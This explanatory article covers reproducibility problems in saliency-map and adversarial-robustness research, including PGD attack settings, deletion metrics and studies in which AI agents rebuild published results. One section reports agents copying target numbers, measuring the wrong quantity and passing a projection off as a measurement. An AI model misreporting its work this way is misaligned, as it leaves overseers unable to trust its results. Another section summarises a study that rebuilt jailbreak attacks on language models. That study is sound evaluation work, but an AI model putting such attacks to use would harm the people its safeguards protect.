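# Reproducibility of saliency and adversarial-robustness results when evaluation code or protocols are incomplete

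## What does it mean to reproduce a saliency or robustness result?

A saliency map gives each pixel of an input image a score that estimates how much the pixel contributed to a trained neural network's output. Some papers call it an attribution map. Adversarial robustness is how well a network keeps giving correct answers on deliberately altered inputs. Both are studied mainly in networks that classify images. Papers on both subjects support their claims with numerical comparisons, showing for example that one saliency method scores better than another, or that a defence keeps more of its accuracy under attack than earlier defences did.

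Reproducing a saliency or robustness result roughly means getting the same number again. Whether this is possible depends on the evaluation protocol, which is the full set of choices (data, preprocessing, settings, metric and aggregation) that turns a model and a method into a reported number. Papers usually describe only part of the protocol. The rest is in the evaluation script, the code that carries out the protocol, which authors do not always release.

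### Saliency maps and the missing answer key

The simplest saliency map starts from a linear model, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Suppose that a classifier computed its score for a class c as a weighted sum of pixel values:

S_c(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image written out as one long list of numbers, w holds one weight per number, and b is a constant. The size of a weight would then be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the input:

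w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀

A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel changes the class score a lot. Each pixel in a colour image has three values and so three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. For their published examples, they also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. Neither step follows from the formula, so someone who knows only that the map is "the gradient of the class score" will not guess both.

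Later methods are more elaborate. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by its average gradient, and sums them into a coarse heatmap. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) needs no gradients. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability that the network outputs for the masked image.

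Different saliency methods give different maps for the same image and network, and there is no known correct map to compare them with, whereas accuracy can be checked against a test set's labels. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried to construct true maps using images they generated by rule, but this worked only for very simple models, and the results did not carry over to realistic ones. Human annotation cannot replace a true map either. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that highlights the road is then correct, but it would count as wrong when compared with a hand-drawn box around the car.

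Without a ground truth to compare against, researchers use faithfulness metrics, which measure how the output changes when features are removed from the input. This approach is sensible, but the result also depends on any unstated choices in the metric.

### Adversarial examples and a search that can fail

An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that the model misclassifies, where the distance between x′ and the original input x is at most ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). The limit ε is called the perturbation budget.

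Two norms are common for measuring distance, and they permit very different attacks. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attack shift all 3,072 values by 8/255, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. With an ℓ2 budget of 8/255, an attack that shifted one value by that much could not change any others.

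Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Its true value depends on the worst permitted change to each input, and Carlini and colleagues note that computing this exactly is usually intractable. So researchers search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark attack. One step is:

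xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

- xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, and y is the correct label.
- θ stands for the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on y.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest. Taking its sign keeps only "up" or "down" for each value.
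- α is the step size.
- Π is the projection. It moves the result back inside the budget, which under the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each value to within ε of the original.

An adversarial example shows that the network fails on that input, but a search that finds none may have been too weak to find one that exists. Robust accuracy under a given attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true value. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of test images correctly against a seven-step PGD attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. Its true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, and the experiment doesn't show how much lower it might be.

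A bug in the attack usually raises the robustness score without causing a crash. It is therefore easier to miss than a bug in most other machine learning work, where a lower score prompts the author to look for the cause. A bug that lets the attack exceed its budget lowers the score instead. Carlini and colleagues remark that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them.

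### Reproduction and reimplementation

Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again with the artifacts the authors released, such as code, data, trained weights, configurations, and logs. Reimplementation means writing new code for the method or its evaluation from the paper's description.

Published definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" conflict. According to Language Log's *Replicability vs. reproducibility*, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout coined "reproducible research" around 1990 for work in which a reader could recalculate each figure from its data, parameters and programs. Other groups later used the same word to mean nearly the opposite. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found that some communities used the two terms "in utter contradiction with each other" and others made no distinction between them.

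The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose badges appear on many computing papers, has swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". Under its current rules, a result is "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the authors' artifacts and "replicated" when the group builds its own. The labels were reversed until 2020, when ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced the swap, made on the advice of a standards body. ACM left the documents that already had badges unaltered, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means the same as a "reproduced" badge from 2021. Anyone who reads that some share of papers "replicated" therefore has to check what the testers did.

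A reproduction establishes that the released code yields the printed number, and it inherits every mistake in that code. A reimplementation also tests whether the printed description is sufficient, and often it is not. In the 2017 text of Mądry and colleagues, for example, the PGD formula takes the gradient at x, the original image, instead of xᵗ, the current one. A programmer who followed the formula exactly would move in the same direction at every step, which amounts to the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against that attack. Most specialists would correct the formula without noticing, and Mądry and colleagues released their code, so the error did little harm. Reimplementation is slow when there is no code to consult. Carlini and colleagues report that one team spent five times longer rebuilding a set of published defences than testing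 them.

A reproduction also needs a standard for how close its results must be to the original. *Reproducible Research* (2020) describes the strict standard, under which re-running the same code on the same data must give essentially the same result. ACM asks for agreement "with stated precision", which seems more workable for methods that involve chance, as long as someone specifies the precision. The gap between two methods can be only slightly larger than the variation between runs. On VGG16, an image classifier, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.0980 for RISE and 0.1014 for LIME, a rival method, where lower is better. The gap is 0.0034, and the standard deviation of RISE's score over three runs was 0.0025.

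### "We evaluate with PGD-20 at ε = 8/255"

This sentence is an incomplete description of an attack, though many readers would take it for a complete one. It gives the number of steps and a figure for the budget but leaves at least the following unspecified.

| Choice | What it is |
|---|---|
| Norm | The distance that ε limits. Readers assume ℓ∞ by convention. |
| Step size | How far each of the twenty steps moves (α in the formula). |
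| Starting point | The original image, or a random point inside the budget. |
| Restarts | How many times the search begins again from a new random point. An input counts as broken if any one run succeeds. |
| Loss | The quantity that the attack pushes up: the usual training loss (cross-entropy), or the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. |
| Input scaling | Whether pixel values run from 0 to 255, run from 0 to 1, or have a mean of zero after standardisation. |
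| Test subset | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images or a sample, and whether images that the network already misclassifies count. |
| Iterate kept | The last image, the one with the highest loss, or any image along the way that fooled the network. |

Even careful authors sometimes report attack settings incompletely or inconsistently. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues give a step size of 2, a random start and "ε = 8", and the reader must infer that pixels run from 0 to 255. They list the number of restarts for their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but not for those on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues, in a guide written to prevent faulty evaluations, pair a maximum distortion of 8/255 with "a step size of 1" in one sentence. They presumably meant 1/255, since a step of 1 on the same scale would be about 32 times the maximum distortion.

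Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report every hyperparameter and how they chose it, so that others can repeat the attack and see how hard the authors tried.

### "We report deletion AUC"

Deletion AUC is a faithfulness metric that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside RISE. The procedure ranks the pixels by the saliency map, removes the N highest-ranked, runs the classifier on what remains, records the probability of the class, and repeats until no pixels are left. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of that probability against the fraction of steps completed. A good map ranks the most important pixels first, so the probability drops early and the area is small. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) interpret a deletion AUC of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before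 the classifier stops recognizing the bird. Strictly, this interpretation requires the probability to stay at one and then drop abruptly to zero, because a gradual decline can produce the same area.

The most consequential open choice is arguably the fill value, which replaces each removed pixel. Researchers use black, grey, the average colour of the dataset, random noise or a blur. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For the companion insertion test, which adds pixels instead, they started from a blurred image because a classifier may label an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. Hama and colleagues call such choices "policies" and hold that the right one depends on the purpose of the study. Tomsett and colleagues found that papers mostly gave no reason for the fill they used.

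Even an exact instruction can be ambiguous. The algorithm in the appendix of *RISE* sets removed pixels to 0. Zero is black in a raw image, but in standardised inputs it is the dataset mean, as Tomsett and colleagues point out for their own network. The algorithm also takes N, the number of pixels per step, as an input, but the appendix gives no value for it.

The sentence leaves several other choices open. One is what the curve tracks. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) allows either the softmax score, which is the class probability, or accuracy, while *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) uses accuracy, with black pixels and 100 images per dataset. Another is when deletion stops. An older, related metric that Hama and colleagues describe replaces blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with noise and stops after 100 steps, when about a sixth of the image is gone.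 Some maps contain negative scores, so the evaluator has to decide whether to rank pixels by signed value, which puts strongly negative pixels last, or by absolute value, which puts them near the front. The evaluator also has to choose between the class that the network predicted and the one on the label. None of these options is wrong, but papers that choose differently measure different things, even if they use the same name for the metric.

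### Three kinds of failure

When an attempt to reproduce a result fails, it can fail in three ways, and they call for different conclusions.

A tester may be unable to run the code because it was never released, a library has changed, the trained weights are missing, or the job needs hardware the tester lacks. The result then remains unchecked, but it has not been refuted.

An evaluation can run to the end and still produce a different number from the one the paper reports. The cause may be an unreported setting, chance, or a difference between the paper and its code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) say in *Position* that authors sometimes raise a benchmark score with test-time tricks, such as combining several models, that the released code omits. A mismatch alone does not show that the paper's claim is false. For example, if the scores of all the methods in a comparison shift by the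 same amount, the ranking does not change.

The hardest failure to see is one where the reproduction matches the reported number but the claim is wrong. A defence may distort the network's gradients so that PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist, a fault known as gradient masking. Anyone who re-runs the original script will then get the same inflated robust accuracy. Saliency metrics can mislead in a similar way. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, was among the best scorers. Its score was perfectly repeatable but gave no evidence that the map reflected the network's reasoning.

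Releasing code deals with much of the first failure and helps to trace the second. It does less on its own for a wrong claim, since the release includes the faulty evaluation. Carlini and colleagues still rank full source code and trained models among the most useful safeguards, because other people can then run their own attacks instead of repeating the original ones.

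## How often can others rebuild the published results?

Several groups have counted how many published results other people could run or rebuild. Their rates range from about 2% to 70%, largely because they counted different things. Getting code to start without an error is much easier than reproducing an entry in a published table.

None of the studies below sampled only papers on image saliency maps or on adversarially altered images. The closest are a review of variants of one explanation method, a set of rebuilt attacks on language models, and a check of projects in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. The others give only a rough idea of what to expect for saliency and robustness, because most cover machine learning in general or its use in computer security, and one comes from outside machine learning.

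### Audits by people

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues audited nearly 750 machine-learning papers published at four leading computer security conferences from 2013 to 2022. The manual checks took more than eight person-years, according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). Keita and Homan, in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), report that 40% of the papers came with artifacts and 44% of those artifacts ran, so about 18% of the papers, or about 130, had available, working code. The results in the other 82% remain unchecked, which does not mean they are wrong.

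During those years, the conferences began setting up artifact evaluation committees, whose volunteers test the code that authors submit. Keita and Homan report that the committees made no statistically significant difference to how many papers had artifacts or how many artifacts worked. The totals cover every use of machine learning in security, with no separate rate for work on adversarial examples.

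An audit that only runs code misses results that are repeatable but misleading. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* describes an earlier review by Arp and colleagues, who checked 30 security papers for mistakes in experimental design. They found sampling bias in 90% of the papers and unsuitable threat models in 60%, meaning those papers made unrealistic assumptions about what an attacker knows or can do.

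In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 and succeeded with 63.5% of them. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that he counted a paper as a success if at least 75% of its claims held up. The strongest predictor of success was readability, meaning clear implementation details and informative pseudocode. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped, although authors who answer questions may also be the ones whose work is well organized.

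Raff's rate is much higher than 18%, but the two are hard to compare. He wrote the code himself, so he did not need a paper's repository, and a paper could count as reproduced with a quarter of its claims unconfirmed. His sample is made up of papers he had tried to implement, so it is not random. It also ends in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues established PGD as a benchmark attack, so it can include little of the robustness work that followed.

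Other audits measured only what papers document. Keita and Homan cite a survey by Gundersen and Kjensmo of 400 papers from two general AI conferences. None of the papers documented every variable needed for reproduction, and a typical paper documented 20–30% of them. If the papers Raff tried to reproduce were similar, he must have supplied many of the missing details himself.

The lowest rate comes from outside machine learning. Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, checked 168 papers on optimisation methods modelled on natural selection. About 37% supplied some material beyond the paper itself. Only three papers, under 2%, supplied enough to attempt a full reproduction without writing to the authors. The papers almost always reported summary results but often left out operational details, such as the range of values tried for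 each parameter.

In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) reviewed the many modified versions of LIME, a method for explaining a model's individual predictions, and found no available code for 50% of them. LIME hides random combinations of an image's regions, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs. The weights of the linear model serve as the explanation.

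Knab and colleagues started from the more than 20,000 papers that cite the original LIME paper. They narrowed these down with keywords such as "LIME improvements" and kept papers that set out to fix a known weakness of the method. The sample isn't random, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some work. Their main table lists 48 variants, but most handle tables of data, time series or sound. Six work only on images, and another nine accept images along with text and tables. The 50% figure covers only whether code was available, because they did not test whether it worked.

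Missing code affected which methods later papers compared. Knab and colleagues found that many authors compared a new variant only with the original LIME, and not with other variants meant to fix the same weakness. Authors who included another variant often chose S-LIME or BayLIME because those two had public code. A new method can therefore look like an improvement without having been compared with the most similar methods.

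Code availability may also be getting worse. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted how many papers accepted at five major machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025 had public code. The share with code had risen for several years, but it fell at all five conferences in 2025, and at two of them the decline began in 2023.

### Attempts by AI agents

In 2026 several groups had AI agents, which are language models that can read files, write code and run it, try to rebuild published results. Agents are cheap enough to run on many papers, and they can repeat an attempt under different conditions.

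The study closest to adversarial robustness concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to answer requests that its safety training should have made it refuse. Jailbreaks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used agents to implement 30 attacks from published papers. One agent planned each implementation, a second wrote it, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line. The agents could consult the original code for 22 attacks and had only the papers' text for the other eight. Fang and colleagues then ran each attack under the settings in its paper, as far as they could establish them.

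On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the papers had reported. This looks like near-perfect agreement, but overshoots and undershoots cancel out in such an average. With the signs ignored, the mean gap was 5.7 points, and single attacks ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. Eighteen of the 30 came within five points of the reported rate. (Three of the differences in the results table do not equal the gap between the two rates printed beside them, though correcting them changes the averages only slightly.)

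The procedure also favoured higher rates. When an attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, a more capable agent looked for the cause and revised the code, but an attack that came out 20 points too strong got no such review. Fang and colleagues report that the extra step reduced the mean shortfall of the six attacks reviewed from 16.2 to 7.6 points. On those figures, the average over all 30 attacks would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates without this step.

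Rebuilt attacks succeeded more often when the original code was available. On average, the 22 attacks with code scored 2.0 points above their reported success rates, and the eight without it scored 4.5 points below. Because these groups contain different attacks, Fang and colleagues also built five attacks both ways. The versions built from text alone succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, and those built with the code 86.3%, compared with the 77.0% reported in the papers. Some of the five were chosen because their rebuilt versions had exceeded the reported rates the most, which probably exaggerates the effect of having the code. The papers had mainly left out small details such as default settings, exact prompt layouts, and rules for retrying after a failure. Some gaps may also come from the judge, the model or person that decides whether an answer counts as a success, because Fang and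 colleagues sometimes had to use a different one.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) studied a field closer to saliency maps, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. Their system, MechEvalAgent, reads a project's report, runs its code and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. They applied it to 30 projects, ten written by people and 20 produced by an AI research agent.

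More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility. Few of the projects were human-written, so this rate is weak evidence about published papers. The scoring was also strict, because the system checked each project three times and counted a failure in any of the three. The specific failures are more informative. Many came from missing packages, errors in loading a model, or an environment that did not match the code. One human-written repository, for a method of removing a concept from a language model, lacked the scripts for two analyses in the paper, including its test of robustness to attacks. Another contained a notebook file that would not open. In one AI-generated project, the code computed a correlation on only the first 20 examples, and the report did not mention this. The reported correlation was 0.66, and the full dataset gave 0.72.

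Human reviewers used the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. This comparison is limited evidence because each project had only one reviewer, and all three reviewers were among the paper's authors. Some of the 51 also reflect different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code are a fault. There is firmer evidence that running the code helps. The system agreed with the reviewers on over 80% of checks when it could run the code, but on about 45% when it could only read the report or the files.

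In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested reproducibility in machine learning more broadly by giving four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose in advance one number to reproduce, a tolerance for matching it, and a limit on computing time. The number came from the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the main claim. A separate language model graded each run from its logs and outputs, without relying on the agent's account. Three people graded the runs independently, and their verdicts mostly matched the model's (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

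Only 73 of the 400 runs reproduced the chosen number. The success rate depended on what the authors had released:

| What the authors released | Share of 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code, though the data are public | 13% | 5 of 33 (15%) |

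The remaining 10% of papers had no experiments or relied on material that outsiders could not get. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent with the best rate in the first two rows, reproduced 12% of the papers without code. Chance does not easily explain its drop from 41% to 12%, but it could easily explain the difference between its rates with and without weights, 41% and 27%. For the other three agents, those two rates were within nine points of each other.

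Even with code, data and weights, the best agent failed on most papers. In 76 of the 400 runs, an agent carried out the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. In 63 runs it wrote the method itself and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers, and in 46 it ran the wrong experiment. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so more computing time would probably not have made many of them succeed. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people attempt the same papers, so they could not tell how many of the 76 misses came from the agent, from chance or hardware, or from an error in the paper. They also left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost. The 41% figure probably reflects the abilities of these four agents more than how well the papers were written.

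In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) split the main results tables of 36 papers from the 2026 ICML conference into 1,463 tasks, each a single published number. Five people, working on separate servers, tried to reproduce each number with the code released for its paper. They could use coding agents but had to inspect the scripts and settings themselves.

A task counted as reproduced if the published number was within about three standard deviations of the average of the five attempts, or within 1% of that average, whichever range was wider.

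| Outcome of the human attempts | Share of 1,463 tasks |
|---|---|
| Published number within the range | 70.3% |
| Code ran, but the number did not match | 12.5% |
| Missing artifacts, software dependencies or bugs blocked the run | 12.7% |
| Too much computing power needed, or access restricted | 4.4% |

In these counts, code that cannot run and numbers that do not match are about equally common. The 70.3% is a favourable figure, partly because of how Wang and colleagues chose the papers. They started from papers that the conference had selected as spotlights, kept only those with code, drew 50 at random and then dropped 14, six of them because their code or other artifacts were not available after all. The criterion is also lenient towards noisy experiments, because attempts that vary a lot produce a wide range. In about a third of the reproduced tasks, the five attempts differed from one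 another by more than 10% of the published score. Only 47.9% of all tasks both matched the paper and gave stable results.

### Does an agent's success mean that the paper was complete?

It is tempting to treat an agent as a neutral test of reporting: if a machine can follow the paper, the paper must contain what is needed. However, a capable agent may guess a missing detail correctly. Wang and colleagues set out to measure how much this matters. They write the number from a new attempt as

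Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the expected result of running the specified experiment faithfully, D is the shift caused by departing from it, and ε is chance variation. A setting adds nothing to D if the paper states it and the agent follows it, or if the paper omits it and the agent guesses it correctly. Both cases give the same number, so we cannot tell from a match alone which one occurred.

Wang and colleagues gave four agents the 1,029 tasks that people had already reproduced. Using the code released with the papers, the agents succeeded on 76.4% of the tasks on average, ranging from 67.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 89.2% for Claude Opus 5. All four had the same papers and code, so the 21.6-point spread must come from the agents and the software around them, which differed between vendors, and not from the quality of the papers.

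Next, Claude Opus 5 worked through each paper and recorded what it had figured out in a package of repaired code, installation instructions, scripts to launch each experiment, and a guide explaining its choices. All four agents then retried the tasks in fresh sessions with this package. Average success rose to 92.6%, and the spread between agents shrank to 3.9 points. Gemini gained 23.2 points and Opus 5 only 5.5, as one would expect if the stronger agent had already been working out much of the missing information itself.

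One paper reported a distance between mathematical expressions without explaining that it was the average of four separate distances. An agent working from the original code added the four together and got 60 instead of the published 15. In another project, the code that loaded the data gave all 10,000 validation images the same label without raising an error. The loss was 8.898 instead of the published 2.303, and fixing the labels brought it to 2.288.

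The agents could also see the number they were trying to reach. To catch shortcuts, Wang and colleagues had a separate AI auditor check whether each matching number came from the intended measurement. In their first round of tests with the original code, the auditor rejected 330 of 3,473 matches, or nearly 10%. With the improved package, it rejected 39 of 3,859, or 1%. The rejected results included copied values and measurements of the wrong quantity. One agent timed part of a job and reported its projection for the whole job as a measurement. When two people reviewed a sample of 818 outcomes, they found 39 invalid ones, eight of which the auditor had missed, so some of the remaining matches are probably invalid too.

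The improved package records another agent's choices, so it does not establish what the original authors did, either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can preserve a wrong choice. In the same round, 813 failures became successes with the package, but 136 successes became failures.

*Jailbreak Foundry* also shows that matching the published success rate doesn't prove an attack was rebuilt correctly. One attack that Fang and colleagues rebuilt from text alone succeeded 54.3% of the time, compared with 48.0% in the original paper. It would have passed a check that required only that it be at least as strong as the original. But the version built with the original code succeeded about ten percentage points more often than the text-only version, so the text-only version was clearly not the same procedure.

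A failed rebuild is an equally poor guide to how completely a paper was reported. The best RECLAIM agent reached 41% on papers with everything released, while the ReproBridge agents averaged 76.4% from raw code. Differences in study design help explain the gap. Wang and colleagues removed every task that people had not been able to match, used stronger models overall, and scored each table entry separately, so papers with more entries carried more weight. The success rate also depends on the tolerance. When Wang and colleagues narrowed the accepted range, Gemini's success rate with the original code fell from 67.6% to 47.7% on the same outputs.

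Human replications have the same problem. Raff's 63.5% reproduction rate also depends on which missing details he, as an experienced researcher, could fill in. Agents make the problem easier to study because each attempt can start in a fresh session, with no memory of the previous one. If agents of very different ability all reproduce a result, that is better evidence of complete reporting than a single success by the strongest agent, although they may all have made the same conventional guess.

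### What is missing most often

None of these studies counted every kind of missing material in the same papers, so any ranking combines different samples and relies partly on judgement.

Trained weights are probably what papers most often leave out. In the NeurIPS sample, 44% of papers had released code and data but no weights, compared with 13% that had released no code. A language model made these counts, and people checked only the papers that Salunkhe and colleagues considered for the final benchmark. For explanation methods, code may be missing more often than weights, since half of the LIME variants had no code. Missing weights are a particular problem for saliency and robustness research because a saliency map or a robust accuracy is specific to one trained network. Retraining produces a different network, and the result may change for that reason alone.

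Reproduction also depends on the scripts that start an experiment and turn its output into the reported number. Wang and colleagues reviewed cases in which the improved package had turned a failure into a success. Unclear measurement rules and missing links between output files and table entries together made up about 35% of the reasons. In RECLAIM, 58 of the 73 successful runs used the authors' own entry script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs with records. Part of this difference arises because papers without code have no entry script and are harder to reproduce anyway.

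Configurations are likely third. They are often present but wrong, which a count of released files would not detect. For seven of the 100 RECLAIM papers, a released configuration file or model description gave a different setting from the paper. One ICML paper stated a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but its code used 10⁻³. An automated comparison by Wang and colleagues flagged 238 such contradictions, but no one has confirmed them by hand or measured their effect on the results.

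The software environment seems to cause fewer failures, though each one can stop a run completely. Problems with building or installing software were the main cause of failure in 24 of the 400 RECLAIM runs. Some came from the test machines, whose processors lacked ready-made versions of certain packages. When Wang and colleagues removed one part of their package at a time, the environment turned out to matter more than its place in this ranking suggests:

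| Part removed from the package | Fall in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Repaired code | 5.2 |
| Environment setup | 4.5 |
| Guide to settings and choices | 3.8 |
| Launch scripts | 3.1 |

This test covered 287 tasks from 12 papers, with one agent and one run per condition. The top and bottom rows differ by about six tasks, too few to rank the rows reliably.

None of these studies counted how often papers fail to say which examples they used, so data splits cannot be ranked with any confidence. The correlation computed on 20 examples is one case of this omission. Da Ros and colleagues found that random seeds, which often determine how a program draws a sample, were among the items papers reported least. An undeclared subset is also easy to overlook, because the code runs normally and prints a plausible number.

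## Why does the same saliency method give different maps for the same image?

Someone who has the image, the trained weights and the name of a saliency method must still choose, in roughly the order these steps come up in code, how to scale the pixels, which output to explain, what to compare the image with, which layer to read, how many random samples to draw, and how to turn the resulting numbers into a picture. Any of these choices can change the map, and papers often don't report all of them.

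### Input scaling

Code usually rescales pixel values or subtracts the dataset's mean before passing them to a network, and the network is trained on inputs in that form. If two networks use different scales but always make the same predictions, one would expect a saliency method to give the same map for both. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that several methods give different maps.

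They trained a small network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0. A neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant. If m is the shift added to every image, the second network needs only a new constant:

b₂ = b₁ − w · m

Then w · (x + m) + b₂ equals w · x + b₁, so every later layer computes the same values in both networks. The two networks have the same weights and make the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy.

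The plain gradient gave identical maps for both networks, as did guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel, gave different maps. A neuron with one input shows why. Let w = 2, x = 0.5 and b = 0, so the output is 1. After the shift, x = −0.5 and b = 2, and the output is still 1. Gradient × input gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 before the shift and 2 × (−0.5) = −1 after it, because the shift moves part of the output from the pixel to b, which the method leaves out.

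The shift can be any fixed image, so Kindermans and colleagues calculated one meant to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the saliency map of a digit. Ordinary preprocessing is less extreme, but two groups that scale their inputs differently can still get different gradient × input maps from equivalent networks, even if neither group's code has a bug.

### The output explained

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. A map can explain either. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, derive how the two gradients are related. For class i, with logit zᵢ and probability pᵢ:

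∇pᵢ = pᵢ ( ∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ )

The gradient of class i's probability is proportional to the gradient of its logit minus the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting this average removes whatever raises every logit equally, so a probability map shows what favours class i over its rivals. A logit map also includes features that raise the rivals' logits.

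When a prediction is confident, with pᵢ close to 1, the weighted average in the formula is almost the same as ∇zᵢ, and the two nearly cancel. With two classes and a probability of 0.999, the probability gradient is only about a thousandth of the difference between the logit gradients. Woerl and colleagues use logits for this reason.

Papers do not always make clear whether a gradient map is the derivative of the probability or of the logit. In *SAM*, a study of how settings affect saliency maps, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) define it as the derivative of the probability in the main text and of the logit in the supplement. A reader would have to check the released code to find out which one the study used.

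### The reference input of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares the image x with a reference input x̄ that is supposed to contain no features. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the image and multiplies the average by the difference between them:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇S( x̄ + α(x − x̄) ) dα

- S is the output explained.
- α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the image.
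- ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

The averaging helps with features whose effect on the output has leveled off. At the image itself, a small change to such a feature barely changes the output, so the plain gradient gives it little weight. Code approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of points; Bansal and colleagues used 100.

Papers often write the gradient in the integrated gradients formula as ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x, which is easy to misread. The method needs the gradient of S at the intermediate point, but differentiating the whole expression with respect to x adds an extra factor of α. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) makes this mistake in a worked example with a linear model and gets half the correct attribution. Rescaling the map corrects the error for that model. In a deep network, the extra factor would give more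 weight to points near the image and so change the map's pattern.

The method does not specify which reference to use. Many programs use an array of zeros, which gave Kindermans and colleagues different maps for their two MNIST networks. Zero means black on the first network's pixel scale but white, the colour of the pen strokes, on the second's. When they used the darkest pixel value in each dataset instead, the maps were identical. In the one-input example, this choice makes the attributions equal, since 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1 and 2 × (−0.5 − (−1)) = 1.

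This repair works because the reference shifts with the data, so x − x̄ stays the same. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern, because a plain dark image no longer corresponded to the original black one. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from how the data vary, was unaffected by the checkerboard shift.

A reference can be consistent and still be a poor choice. With a black reference, x − x̄ is zero at every black pixel, so black parts of the image get no attribution even if the network relies on them. A grey reference does the same to grey parts. The map shows what matters relative to the chosen reference, much as the result of a faithfulness test depends on the fill value, so it is hard to interpret unless the paper names the reference.

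### Layer and upsampling in Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM sums the feature maps of a chosen layer, weighted by their average gradients, and sets negative totals to zero. With Aᵏ for the k-th feature map and Z for the number of positions in it:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  and  map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

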